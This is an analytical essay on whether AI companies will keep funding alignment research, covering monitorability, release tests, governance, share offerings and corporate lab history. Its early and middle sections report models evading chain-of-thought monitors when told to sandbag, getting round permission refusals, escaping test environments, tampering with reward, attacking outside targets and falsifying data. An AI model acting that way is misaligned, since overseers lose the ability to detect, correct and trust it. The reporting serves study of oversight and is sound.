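Current models write out their reasoning as they work, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. Monitorability is how well people or other programs can detect misbehaviour by reading this text. Gizmodo noted that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called this way of checking models valuable but "fragile". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the release, reported a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models.

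OpenAI measured this partly by having Astra do a task and then having a second model, the monitor, answer a question about it, such as whether a hint had changed Astra's answer. Monitors that could read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed.

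Another test measured how well a model can control its reasoning on request. OpenAI gave models a problem and an instruction about the chain of thought, for example to alternate capital and small letters or to think about something unrelated. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could evade monitors built to detect such behavior.

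OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text. In a sabotage test, a specialised monitor that saw every action as well as the reasoning caught nearly all attempts. Even so, the company wrote that if later models became harder to monitor by the same amount again, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many forms of misbehaviour.

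OpenAI justified releasing Astra by citing tests in which it was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect security and safety restrictions. These results made the company "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". In one test, after a second model refused permission for an action, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 percent of runs and Astra in none. In another, when the models met a warning or an access restriction in an ordinary work task, Sol looked for a way round it 64 percent of the time and Astra 19 percent. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all customer use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

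So the model had to behave well in tests to be released, but it didn't have to be as easy to check as the previous model. Some of the evidence for good behaviour depends on being able to check. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex and counted serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking. It flagged 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so a model that writes down less of its reasoning might get fewer flags for the same conduct. The test with the refused permission doesn't have this weakness, because it counts what the model did.

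Commercial pressure may make this worse. Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reports that Astra became more capable by doing more of its thinking out of sight. Its looped architecture runs text through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of the work before it writes anything. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But it found that this control rose together with the ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning, an ability customers would presumably like because it saves time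 and money.

OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it did not specify the limit. Specifying one would make monitorability a condition of release, as staying within scope is, and the company would find it much harder to do without the people who work on it.

### Which research a company would miss

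One way to sort alignment research is by whether a customer would notice, or a release test would show it, within a year if the work stopped. The one-year cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches the period over which a product manager would expect a return, and most models on sale today will have successors by then. The release of Astra shows that noticing a problem doesn't always lead to action, so the table's last column gives what has happened so far.

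| Research agenda | Would customers notice? | Would a release test notice? | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Yes, quickly | Yes | OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that pleased users too much |
| Staying within authorised scope | Yes | Yes | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Monitoring of agents | Rarely | Partly | OpenAI paused training and then extended monitoring |
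| Monitorability | No | Yes | OpenAI measured a decrease and released GPT-6 Astra |
| Interpretability | No | Only through tools built on it | OpenAI and Anthropic use parts of it |
| Supervising systems that people cannot check | No | Probably not | OpenAI admits that it lacks a full solution |

Every new model starts out as a text predictor, so the company has to train each one to follow instructions, and users notice immediately if it does this badly.

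Staying within scope became a product requirement when models began to work alone for long periods. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that could keep working towards a goal through repeated attempts. Earlier models had returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its permitted environment. Persistence is part of what makes such a model worth paying for. OpenAI faced the same trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less likely to give up on hard tasks and more likely to go ahead without permission. The need for research on keeping models within scope therefore grows as models improve, which is an unusual advantage for a corporate research programme.

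Customers are poorly placed to judge how well a company monitors its agents, because they rarely see what a monitor catches, and the people harmed when one fails may not be customers. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. The company does notice these problems, and it pays for the monitoring. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). That is a large expense for something that sells no extra product, so the company has a good reason to fund research on monitors that use less compute. Much of this work could still go to security engineers, so a lasting need for monitoring doesn't guarantee a lasting alignment team.

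The commercial need for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is more mixed. OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more compute-intensive checks. The company is also putting more compute into understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic is using interpretability to find out whether its models realised they were on the real internet during the incidents it disclosed in July. If all interpretability research stopped tomorrow, the existing detectors would probably keep working for a while, perhaps with some adjustment for each new model. In the first year, nobody would miss the more ambitious work towards a full account of why a model does what it does.

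Demand could still shift toward methods based on models' internal activity. If chains of thought keep getting harder to monitor, a company that wants to know what its agents are doing will need another way to find out, and OpenAI lists these methods among its possible alternatives.

Commercial need gives the least protection to research on supervising systems whose work people cannot check. Training on human feedback assumes that a person can tell a good answer from a bad one. That assumption fails when a model writes a program or a proof too long or too difficult for anyone to assess, and a customer may well be satisfied with a wrong answer of this kind. Release tests have the same problem, because the testers need some way to know the right answer. Researchers can partly get round this by using problems whose answers they know but the human supervisors do not. OpenAI conceded in September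 that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned AI systems that improve themselves (Fortune, 2026), but no current sale depends on solving this problem.

A research agenda can move up this list over time. Training on human feedback would have been near the bottom in 2017, and whether a model stayed within the scope of its task mattered little to customers while models only answered questions. This is a good argument for a company to fund research before it can see a use for it. Heads of corporate laboratories made the same argument for decades, with mixed success.

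### Whether companies use what alignment teams find

Companies use most of the alignment methods described so far, contrary to the prediction that a parent company leaves research unused. OpenAI, for example, builds its products with human feedback and monitors its own agents with detectors based on internal activity.

Anthropic has also deliberately trained a faulty model to learn about its own products. Its researchers suspected that training a model on tasks where it could cheat leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. To test this, they trained one on 80 real training environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic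 concluded that its spending on cleaning up training environments in the spring was a major reason why its products are unlikely to behave that way, though it says the cleaning was imperfect. A comparison with deliberately bad training can't show how much each step of the cleaning achieved, but the experiment answered a question that the people who train Anthropic's models had to settle.

There is at least one counterexample. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, it already had researchers working on related problems, such as models that mirror the user and users who rely on them emotionally. OpenAI later acknowledged that this research was not yet part of its release decisions, and it had no test for sycophancy at that stage. It began to fix this only after the release had failed publicly.

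The record of adoption is also skewed in the companies' favor, because they describe the methods they use in release documents and have little reason to list the ones they dropped. Nobody seems to have counted, as Arora and colleagues did with patents, how many alignment papers a company goes on to use. The prediction that parent companies leave research unused therefore seems wrong for techniques that apply to the current model, and untested for much of the other alignment work.

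Adoption of its methods doesn't guarantee an alignment team's future either. Once a method becomes routine, the engineers who train the company's models can run it without its inventors. If managers at AI companies mainly reward recent work, as Arora and colleagues' results suggest managers elsewhere did, an alignment team will get little credit in 2026 for what it contributed in 2022.

### Patching a model so that it can ship

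A sceptic could accept all this and still object that the work only fixes the faults that release tests find. Researchers train a fault away, the model passes the test, and the company sells it, but the disposition that produced the fault may remain. On this view, as alignment research becomes more useful for releasing models, it helps the company more quickly release models that nobody understands.

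Some evidence supports the sceptic. Anthropic's reward for honesty taught a model to pile on caveats, an example of a patch that changes the symptom. OpenAI found signs in Astra's reasoning that the model suspected a test in 9.6 percent of the replayed Codex tasks, against 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41 to 51 percent of Astra's runs, depending on the reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But Apollo said low rates like Astra's are not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model so often suspected a test and Apollo had little time.

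The UK government's AI Security Institute found a fault that OpenAI's training had not removed. It gave Astra very hard simulated cybersecurity problems in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into a simulated open-source project. Astra's two predecessors were less likely to do this, according to Mint. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra did it in only 2 of 500 runs. Clearer instructions can thus prevent most of these attacks, provided that somebody thinks to include them beforehand. The institute couldn't tell how much of Astra's behavior was due to it suspecting a simulation.

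The usual reply is that patches still reduce harm. When OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with the default rule about asking for confirmation, 3.0 percent of runs ended in unintended outcomes such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases, compared with 8.0 percent for Sol. Users benefit from this reduction even if nobody understands what caused it. Astra also did better on several evaluations that OpenAI built after the training had finished, which is some evidence that it learned more than how to pass the tests.

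This part of the reply seems right for each task a model does, but it is less clear for all tasks together. If a better-behaved model persuades companies to hand over ten times as many tasks, with wider permissions, the number of accidents may rise even as the rate falls. OpenAI's marketing makes this more than a theoretical worry, because success at alignment leads to more use when alignment is a selling point. Five days after the release, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI executive Sarah Friar, called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

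Defenders can also argue that fixing product problems supports deeper research. The experiment with 80 flawed training environments is a fair example, because Anthropic needed to explain incidents in its products and got a general finding about how cheating spreads. Incidents also led OpenAI to put more compute into understanding how its models reason. But companies could assign the same researchers and computers to the next release, and monitoring overhead of about 20 percent uses machines that research also needs. Neither company has promised to spend a fixed share of its alignment budget on questions that no release depends on. Without such a commitment, deeper work depends on a product problem happening to raise a deep question, or on the company's leaders valuing the work for reasons other than profit.

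## Safety missions, owners and investors

A company may fund research that earns too little if its leaders value the work apart from profit, which makes M in the funding condition large. Few companies that ran laboratories had such leaders. Xerox began as a maker of photographic paper and DuPont as a maker of gunpowder, and both took up science because they hoped to profit from it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said from the start that they wanted advanced AI to be safe, and looked for large investors afterwards. M is therefore more likely to be large at these two companies than at others.

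### How a mission reaches a research budget

A mission affects a budget only through people who have power over that budget. The most direct route is the beliefs of the people in charge. A chief executive who thinks that a misaligned AI system could kill people may approve a project that a finance director would refuse. This protection ends when the chief executive leaves, and it can fail even if he stays and his beliefs don't change. If he believes that the world is safer with his company ahead of its rivals, he will treat the research that keeps it ahead as part of the mission too, and alignment research gains no advantage.

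A safety mission also affects recruitment. Some people join a company because of its mission and may accept lower pay for it, as Stern's scientists did for autonomy. A company that dropped the mission would have to pay them more or lose them. But the people who leave in protest are the ones who would have resisted the next change. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its top safety and policy executives was leaving. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) notes that several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic. Such moves may not harm the field, but they leave fewer people at OpenAI to object.

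Founders can also try to protect the mission through legal control of the company, for example by giving a body with no financial interest the right to choose directors. Beliefs and staff change, and alignment research may need support for a long time. If there is a 90 percent chance each year that the leaders still care enough to keep funding the research, the chance that they fund it for ten years in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Control rights are meant to raise the yearly chance, but they work only if the people who hold them can use them without wrecking the company.

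### OpenAI's nonprofit and its investors

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Its early tax filings described a goal of benefiting humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity and promised to stop competing and start helping if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter defines artificial general intelligence, roughly, as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capped what investors could earn from it and put it under the nonprofit's board.

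That board used its greatest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board's control rights failed because the employees and the main investor could have moved the company's work elsewhere. Recruitment didn't help the board either, as many of the employees who threatened to leave were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The episode was not a clean test of the mission, however, because the board had not said that the dismissal was about safety.

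Investors later pushed OpenAI to change its structure. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured, according to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the new company, Microsoft holds 27 percent, and employees and other investors own the rest. Gioino describes this as giving up 74 percent of control, but the foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so its share of control is not the same as its share of the profits. On paper, it has about as much power as the board had in 2023, and that power would be about as hard to use.

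OpenAI's mission statement changed as well. Gioino counts six changes in nine years of tax filings, but the six versions she prints show only five. In the filing for 2024, published in November 2025, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" and reduced the mission to ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who noticed the omission, argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it.

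OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission statement is weaker evidence of a retreat from safety than the headlines suggested. The word appears only in the statements for 2022 and 2023, and the older ones use the phrase "safe AI technology". The new wording also closely follows the 2018 charter, so OpenAI did not invent it to please investors. In the same filing, OpenAI removed the phrase about having no need to generate a financial return, which had put the work ahead of the investors. That deletion probably matters more for a research budget.

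### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made it a public benefit corporation. That status requires its directors to balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. This duty lets the board spend money on safety but hardly forces it to. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they are seldom the people a dangerous model would hurt.

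The stronger protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in the company. They hold Class T stock, which pays them nothing but lets them elect directors. After the share sale of November 2026, the trust elects four of the seven directors. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can elect directors who would.

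A sufficiently large majority of stockholders can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust's designers called this a failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats it as a reason to doubt the whole arrangement. The post adds that groups of stockholders, rather than the trustees, can enforce the trust agreement, and that public documents did not make clear what this meant.

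The 2026 filing settled part of this argument by showing who has the votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, and another class gives employees a vote on a few questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Ordinary investors cannot outvote the founders or the trust. The structure therefore protects Anthropic's mission from its shareholders much better than from its founders, and M depends heavily on what those seven people continue to believe.

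Under the filing, once most of the co-founders have left, the directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, which makes it slower for outsiders to take over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust will then matter more. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee raises a similar doubt. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They may be very good at asking whether managers have followed a procedure, but they might not notice if the company stopped paying for research into supervising systems that people cannot check, because no procedure would have been broken.

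### Google, Meta and xAI

Alignment teams have less protection at the other large developers. In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders had long worried about the safety of advanced AI. DeepMind later sought a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind's leaders can still argue for alignment research inside Google, but they have no voting power over its decisions. However, Google funds its AI research largely from advertising profits. This makes it the closest of these companies to the old AT&T, which also had a dependable business to support its laboratory.

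Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's arrangement with Meta's, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. Meta's research lab FAIR lost ground to commercial AI teams even though no investor could remove him. Founder control prevents investors from taking control, but the founder may want the same things they do.

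Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, and the company gave up that status the following year. It now belongs to SpaceX, which Musk controls and which went public in June 2026. The case shows how easily a company can drop the legal form when its owner no longer wants it. Funding for alignment research at Google, Meta and xAI therefore depends mainly on the commercial need described in the previous section and on the views of one or two people.

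### A pledge withdrawn and a pledge made

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is evidence about M in both directions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if one careful developer stops, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

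That argument has some merit, because a lone pause might achieve very little if rivals would train the same model a few months later with weaker safeguards. But it makes the promise to pause depend on the competition. The promise lapses when the race is close, which is when investors and customers would press hardest against a pause. A company could make the same argument about alignment research. If a rival spends less on it and trains faster, the mission gives a leader who thinks his company must stay in front a reason to spend less too.

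Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, put the new policy on a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The list also includes compute deals worth $500 billion and an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices. Anthropic had delayed its model Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China, filtered biological questions so aggressively that it annoyed customers, and fought the US Department of War over military use. Amodei conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sacrificed a lot, but he thinks circumstances forced several of these choices. Anthropic's IPO filing adds that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What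 Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. These choices are decent evidence that the leaders will give up money for safety in general. They are not evidence about whether the leaders will fund long-term alignment research, because turning away customers doesn't pay for experiments.

In September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which urged the whole industry to slow down. He argued that an extra year or two, if companies used it to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whether or not other companies did the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that evaluators from several independent organisations would get access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what Anthropic's own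 risk assessors have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key figures. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match this at OpenAI.

Embedded evaluators can't set a research budget, but they could make cuts harder to hide, and so make it harder for a company to abandon its mission quietly. The closest thing to a trial so far is a review of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its researchers, which METR reported on 5 November. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the safety work, said that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his own. He added that Anthropic had redacted a lot, partly because the material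 was commercially sensitive and partly because it might help others to go faster. The review began before the September commitment and is separate from it, but it suggests that outsiders will be able to publish an unwelcome main finding, though perhaps not the details behind it.

Mowshowitz reads the share filing as saying that Anthropic will accept the evaluators but will not slow down on its own. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and release for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions conflict if Anthropic lacks that confidence while its rivals keep going. In its February policy, Anthropic decided that it would continue in that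 case.

### What investors did to the old laboratories

The third prediction from lab history is that a research budget depends on the parent company's finances and investors. Bell Labs is the best case for thinking a mission can prevent this. AT&T's public mission was to provide affordable telephone service for everyone, and governments tolerated its near-monopoly in return for that promise. Its local telephone companies paid a small percentage of their revenue towards research and other central services, and regulators let them recover the cost from customers. Researchers at Bell Labs could count on that money in good years and bad.

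The breakup of AT&T in 1984 and the competition that followed ended this arrangement. AT&T's reported R&D spending fell 84 percent, from $4,083 million in 1995 to $640 million in 1996. Most of the missing spending had moved to Lucent, the equipment business that AT&T spun off in 1996 along with Bell Labs. The researchers lost a parent company with a large and steady income, and their mission did not outlast that income. Lucent depended on selling equipment to telephone companies, and when the telecoms boom collapsed in 2001, its sales and its laboratory both shrank.

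Investors can act on a laboratory directly, as the case of DuPont shows. DuPont's scientists were first authors on 749 papers in 1994 and on 245 in 2015. The company closed its central laboratory in January 2016, after pressure from Nelson Peltz, an investor who buys stakes in companies and campaigns for changes. Peltz can't explain most of the fall in papers, since his fund only disclosed its stake in 2013. DuPont had also agreed to merge with Dow a month before the closure, so investor pressure was not the only cause of the closure. The case is relevant to AI companies because shareholders rejected Peltz's candidates for the board in May 2015, yet within a year DuPont had a new chief executive and no central laboratory. An investor who can't win a vote may still get much of what he wants if managers worry about the share price.

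Investors may also influence a company before they ask for anything. By one account, IBM played down a discovery that won its scientists a Nobel Prize when speaking to investors, presumably to avoid looking like a company that spent money on physics. That is a single anecdote, and IBM's record is otherwise the least gloomy of the three. It lost about $8 billion in 1993, yet its number of researchers with doctorates barely fell. A severe financial crisis does not always empty a laboratory, though it may change what its researchers work on.

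### The share offerings and the money for safety

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares closed the first day 17 percent above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), although American share indexes were at seven-month lows.

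Anthropic is not short of cash. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. The company held $131.8 billion at the end of September, before the share sale. But it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Third-quarter revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, so Anthropic can pay easily for now, but later only if sales keep growing fast. Unlike AT&T's customers, who had few alternatives, Anthropic's can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon.

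Anthropic warned investors that its public benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that reduced near-term shareholder value. This gives the directors some legal and moral cover if they later choose safety over profit. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that these risks include models resisting being shut down. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. But companies list risks mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and disclosing a risk doesn't commit them to spending money on reducing it.

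The filing gives investors very little information about the safety budget. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, but its breakdown has no line for safety. Anthropic treats computing as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides to divide it.

The best available number comes from Anthropic's September measurements, reported in Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research, and 12 percent of the portion used for research carried out by AI itself. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counts work as capability work when it advances safety and capability equally. If 6 percent of all spending on training,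 research and internal use went to safety, that would be roughly $400 million in half a year. This estimate is crude because it assumes the week was typical, leaves out salaries, and uses a "safety" category that covers more than alignment. Still, $400 million is a lot of money for research that mostly earns nothing directly, though it is a small part of what a company with a safety mission spends on its models.

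Investors could easily single out DuPont's central laboratory, which had its own building and budget. Nobody can easily campaign against safety research that uses a few percent of a shared pool of computers, but outsiders also wouldn't notice if that share fell from 6 percent to 3. Anthropic says it will publish the measurements regularly, and the embedded evaluators are supposed to monitor figures like these. If both happen, outsiders will be able to check in a year or two whether safety's share moves with the company's finances.

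The shortage of computers increases the pressure. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply. Alignment experiments therefore use computing time that Anthropic could have sold or used to train a better model, so the real K in the funding condition is higher than the price of the machines. A slump in sales could even help alignment research for a while. Anthropic has promised to buy the capacity whatever happens to demand, so letting researchers use idle computers would cost it almost nothing, though managers short of cash would probably try to rent them out.

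OpenAI filed for its IPO confidentially and has not published a prospectus, so there is no public filing in which to look for its safety spending. In September it ruled out a 2026 IPO. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company was putting safety first, and Altman told Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, that it would not rush. That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while it was trying to raise $30 billion. Shelving the model counts against a simple version of the third prediction, in which a company that needs investors ships whatever it has. It may also have reassured investors who feared an expensive accident.

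By December, OpenAI was finding it harder to raise money. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), it now wants no more than $20 billion, at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of at least $1.4 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it had expected. It expects to go public in the first half of 2027.

A safety mission therefore weakens half of the third prediction, and only at Anthropic, where investors have few ways to vote against research they dislike. Even there, DuPont's history suggests that a falling share price could partly substitute for those votes. OpenAI's investors have already obtained a change in the company's structure. The other half of the prediction, that budgets follow the parent's finances, has barely been tested, because sales at both companies have grown enormously for as long as they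 have had alignment teams of any size. A mission did not keep Bell Labs funded once its guaranteed income had gone, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has ever had a guaranteed income. OpenAI will probably be tested first, since it still has to persuade new investors and Anthropic has just finished doing so.

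## Short time horizons

A company without a guaranteed income finds it hardest to pay for research whose results are ten years away. Alignment teams seldom ask their employers to wait that long. These companies release new models every few months and expect very capable systems within a few years, so T, the wait in the funding condition, is small. If long waits ended corporate research, alignment research should be safer. But whatever brings a result into use sooner also tends to bring it to rivals sooner.

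### Two years instead of ten

The example project from earlier cost 10 and had an even chance of being useful. If useful, it would bring a benefit of 40 and a loss of 10 to rivals, for an expected gain of 15. With a ten-year wait, the project was worth about 3. With a two-year wait, discounting multiplies the expected gain by 0.85², or about 0.72, so the project is worth 10.8. The other rows of the table each change one more term.

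| Case | T | L | M | Value, including M | Funded at a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long wait | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | No |
| Short wait | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10.8 | Yes |
| Short wait, rivals copy faster | 2 | 25 | 0 | 5.4 | No |
| The same, with a safety mission | 2 | 25 | 5 | 10.4 | Yes |

In the third row, everyone in the field is preparing a similar model, so everyone can use the same result at once. The company would refuse the project once L passed about 12, even if L never reached 25. A mission can make up the difference, but only if the leaders value the work, apart from profit, at half of what it costs.

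A short wait makes research less sensitive to the parent's finances. When d falls from 0.85 to 0.80, a two-year project loses about 11 percent of its value, while the ten-year project loses 45 percent. In this example, the 11 percent loss still pushes the two-year project's value below its cost because the margin was so thin.

The formula also contains an implicit deadline. Suppose a company expects to hand much of its research to AI systems in 2028. A method for supervising those systems would be very useful in 2027 and much less so in 2031, so a project that needs five years of work has a low p, however important its question. Short horizons therefore favour quick projects, as GE's business units did once they controlled the laboratory's project money.

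### Xerography and superconductivity

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Bell Laboratories, blamed shorter intervals for much of the decline while it was still going on. *The decline of unfettered research* (1995) compares two inventions. Chester Carlson invented xerography, the process behind the photocopier, in 1937, and Xerox began to sell it in 1950. Hardly anyone else was interested, so Xerox had time to patent a range of related techniques and kept the benefits to itself for over two decades. In 1987 two scientists at IBM's Zurich laboratory announced high-temperature superconductivity. Within weeks, groups at Bell Labs, two American universities and elsewhere had made important further discoveries. If a large industry had followed, IBM would have had to share it with the owners of patents on those discoveries.

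No large industry followed, so the example shows how fast rivals had learned to move but not how much their speed hurt IBM. Odlyzko also said he was concentrating on the negative side rather than giving a balanced account. But his claim fits Arora and colleagues' later finding that rivals' patents came to cite corporate science much more often.

He also made an argument about d. A farmer won't invest in improving the land if a risk-free bank deposit pays 50 percent a year. Similarly, a company that can earn a great deal by building on what it already knows will turn down distant projects even when it expects them to do very well. A required return of 50 percent means a d of about 0.67. At that rate the two-year project in the table is worth 6.7, and a one-year version only just covers its cost. This is a real danger for alignment research, which competes with paying customers for scarce computers.

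Odlyzko's third point applies less well to alignment. He compared research to racing against a moving escalator, because when microprocessors double in power every 18 months, a 25 percent improvement gives a researcher a lead of only six months, and a manager may prefer to wait. Waiting for the next model doesn't reliably improve alignment and may leave the manager with a worse problem. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

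### How short the horizon is

For research on a fault in today's models, T is the time until the next release. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that METR added five successive models in OpenAI's GPT-5 line to its measurements between August 2025 and April 2026. METR needs at least a week or two to measure one model, and it had no result for GPT-5.5 when it last updated the page.

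For research on supervising systems more capable than people, T is the time until such systems exist, and forecasters' estimates of it differ by decades. The best-known evidence for a short T is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. On the original chart, that length doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

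The chart became less reliable as models improved. In January METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took a person eight hours or longer, and it now regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In March METR (2026) described a correction that cut recent models' results by up to 20 percent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that a task gets steadily harder for a model as it gets longer for a person. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth may have required little improvement in the models.

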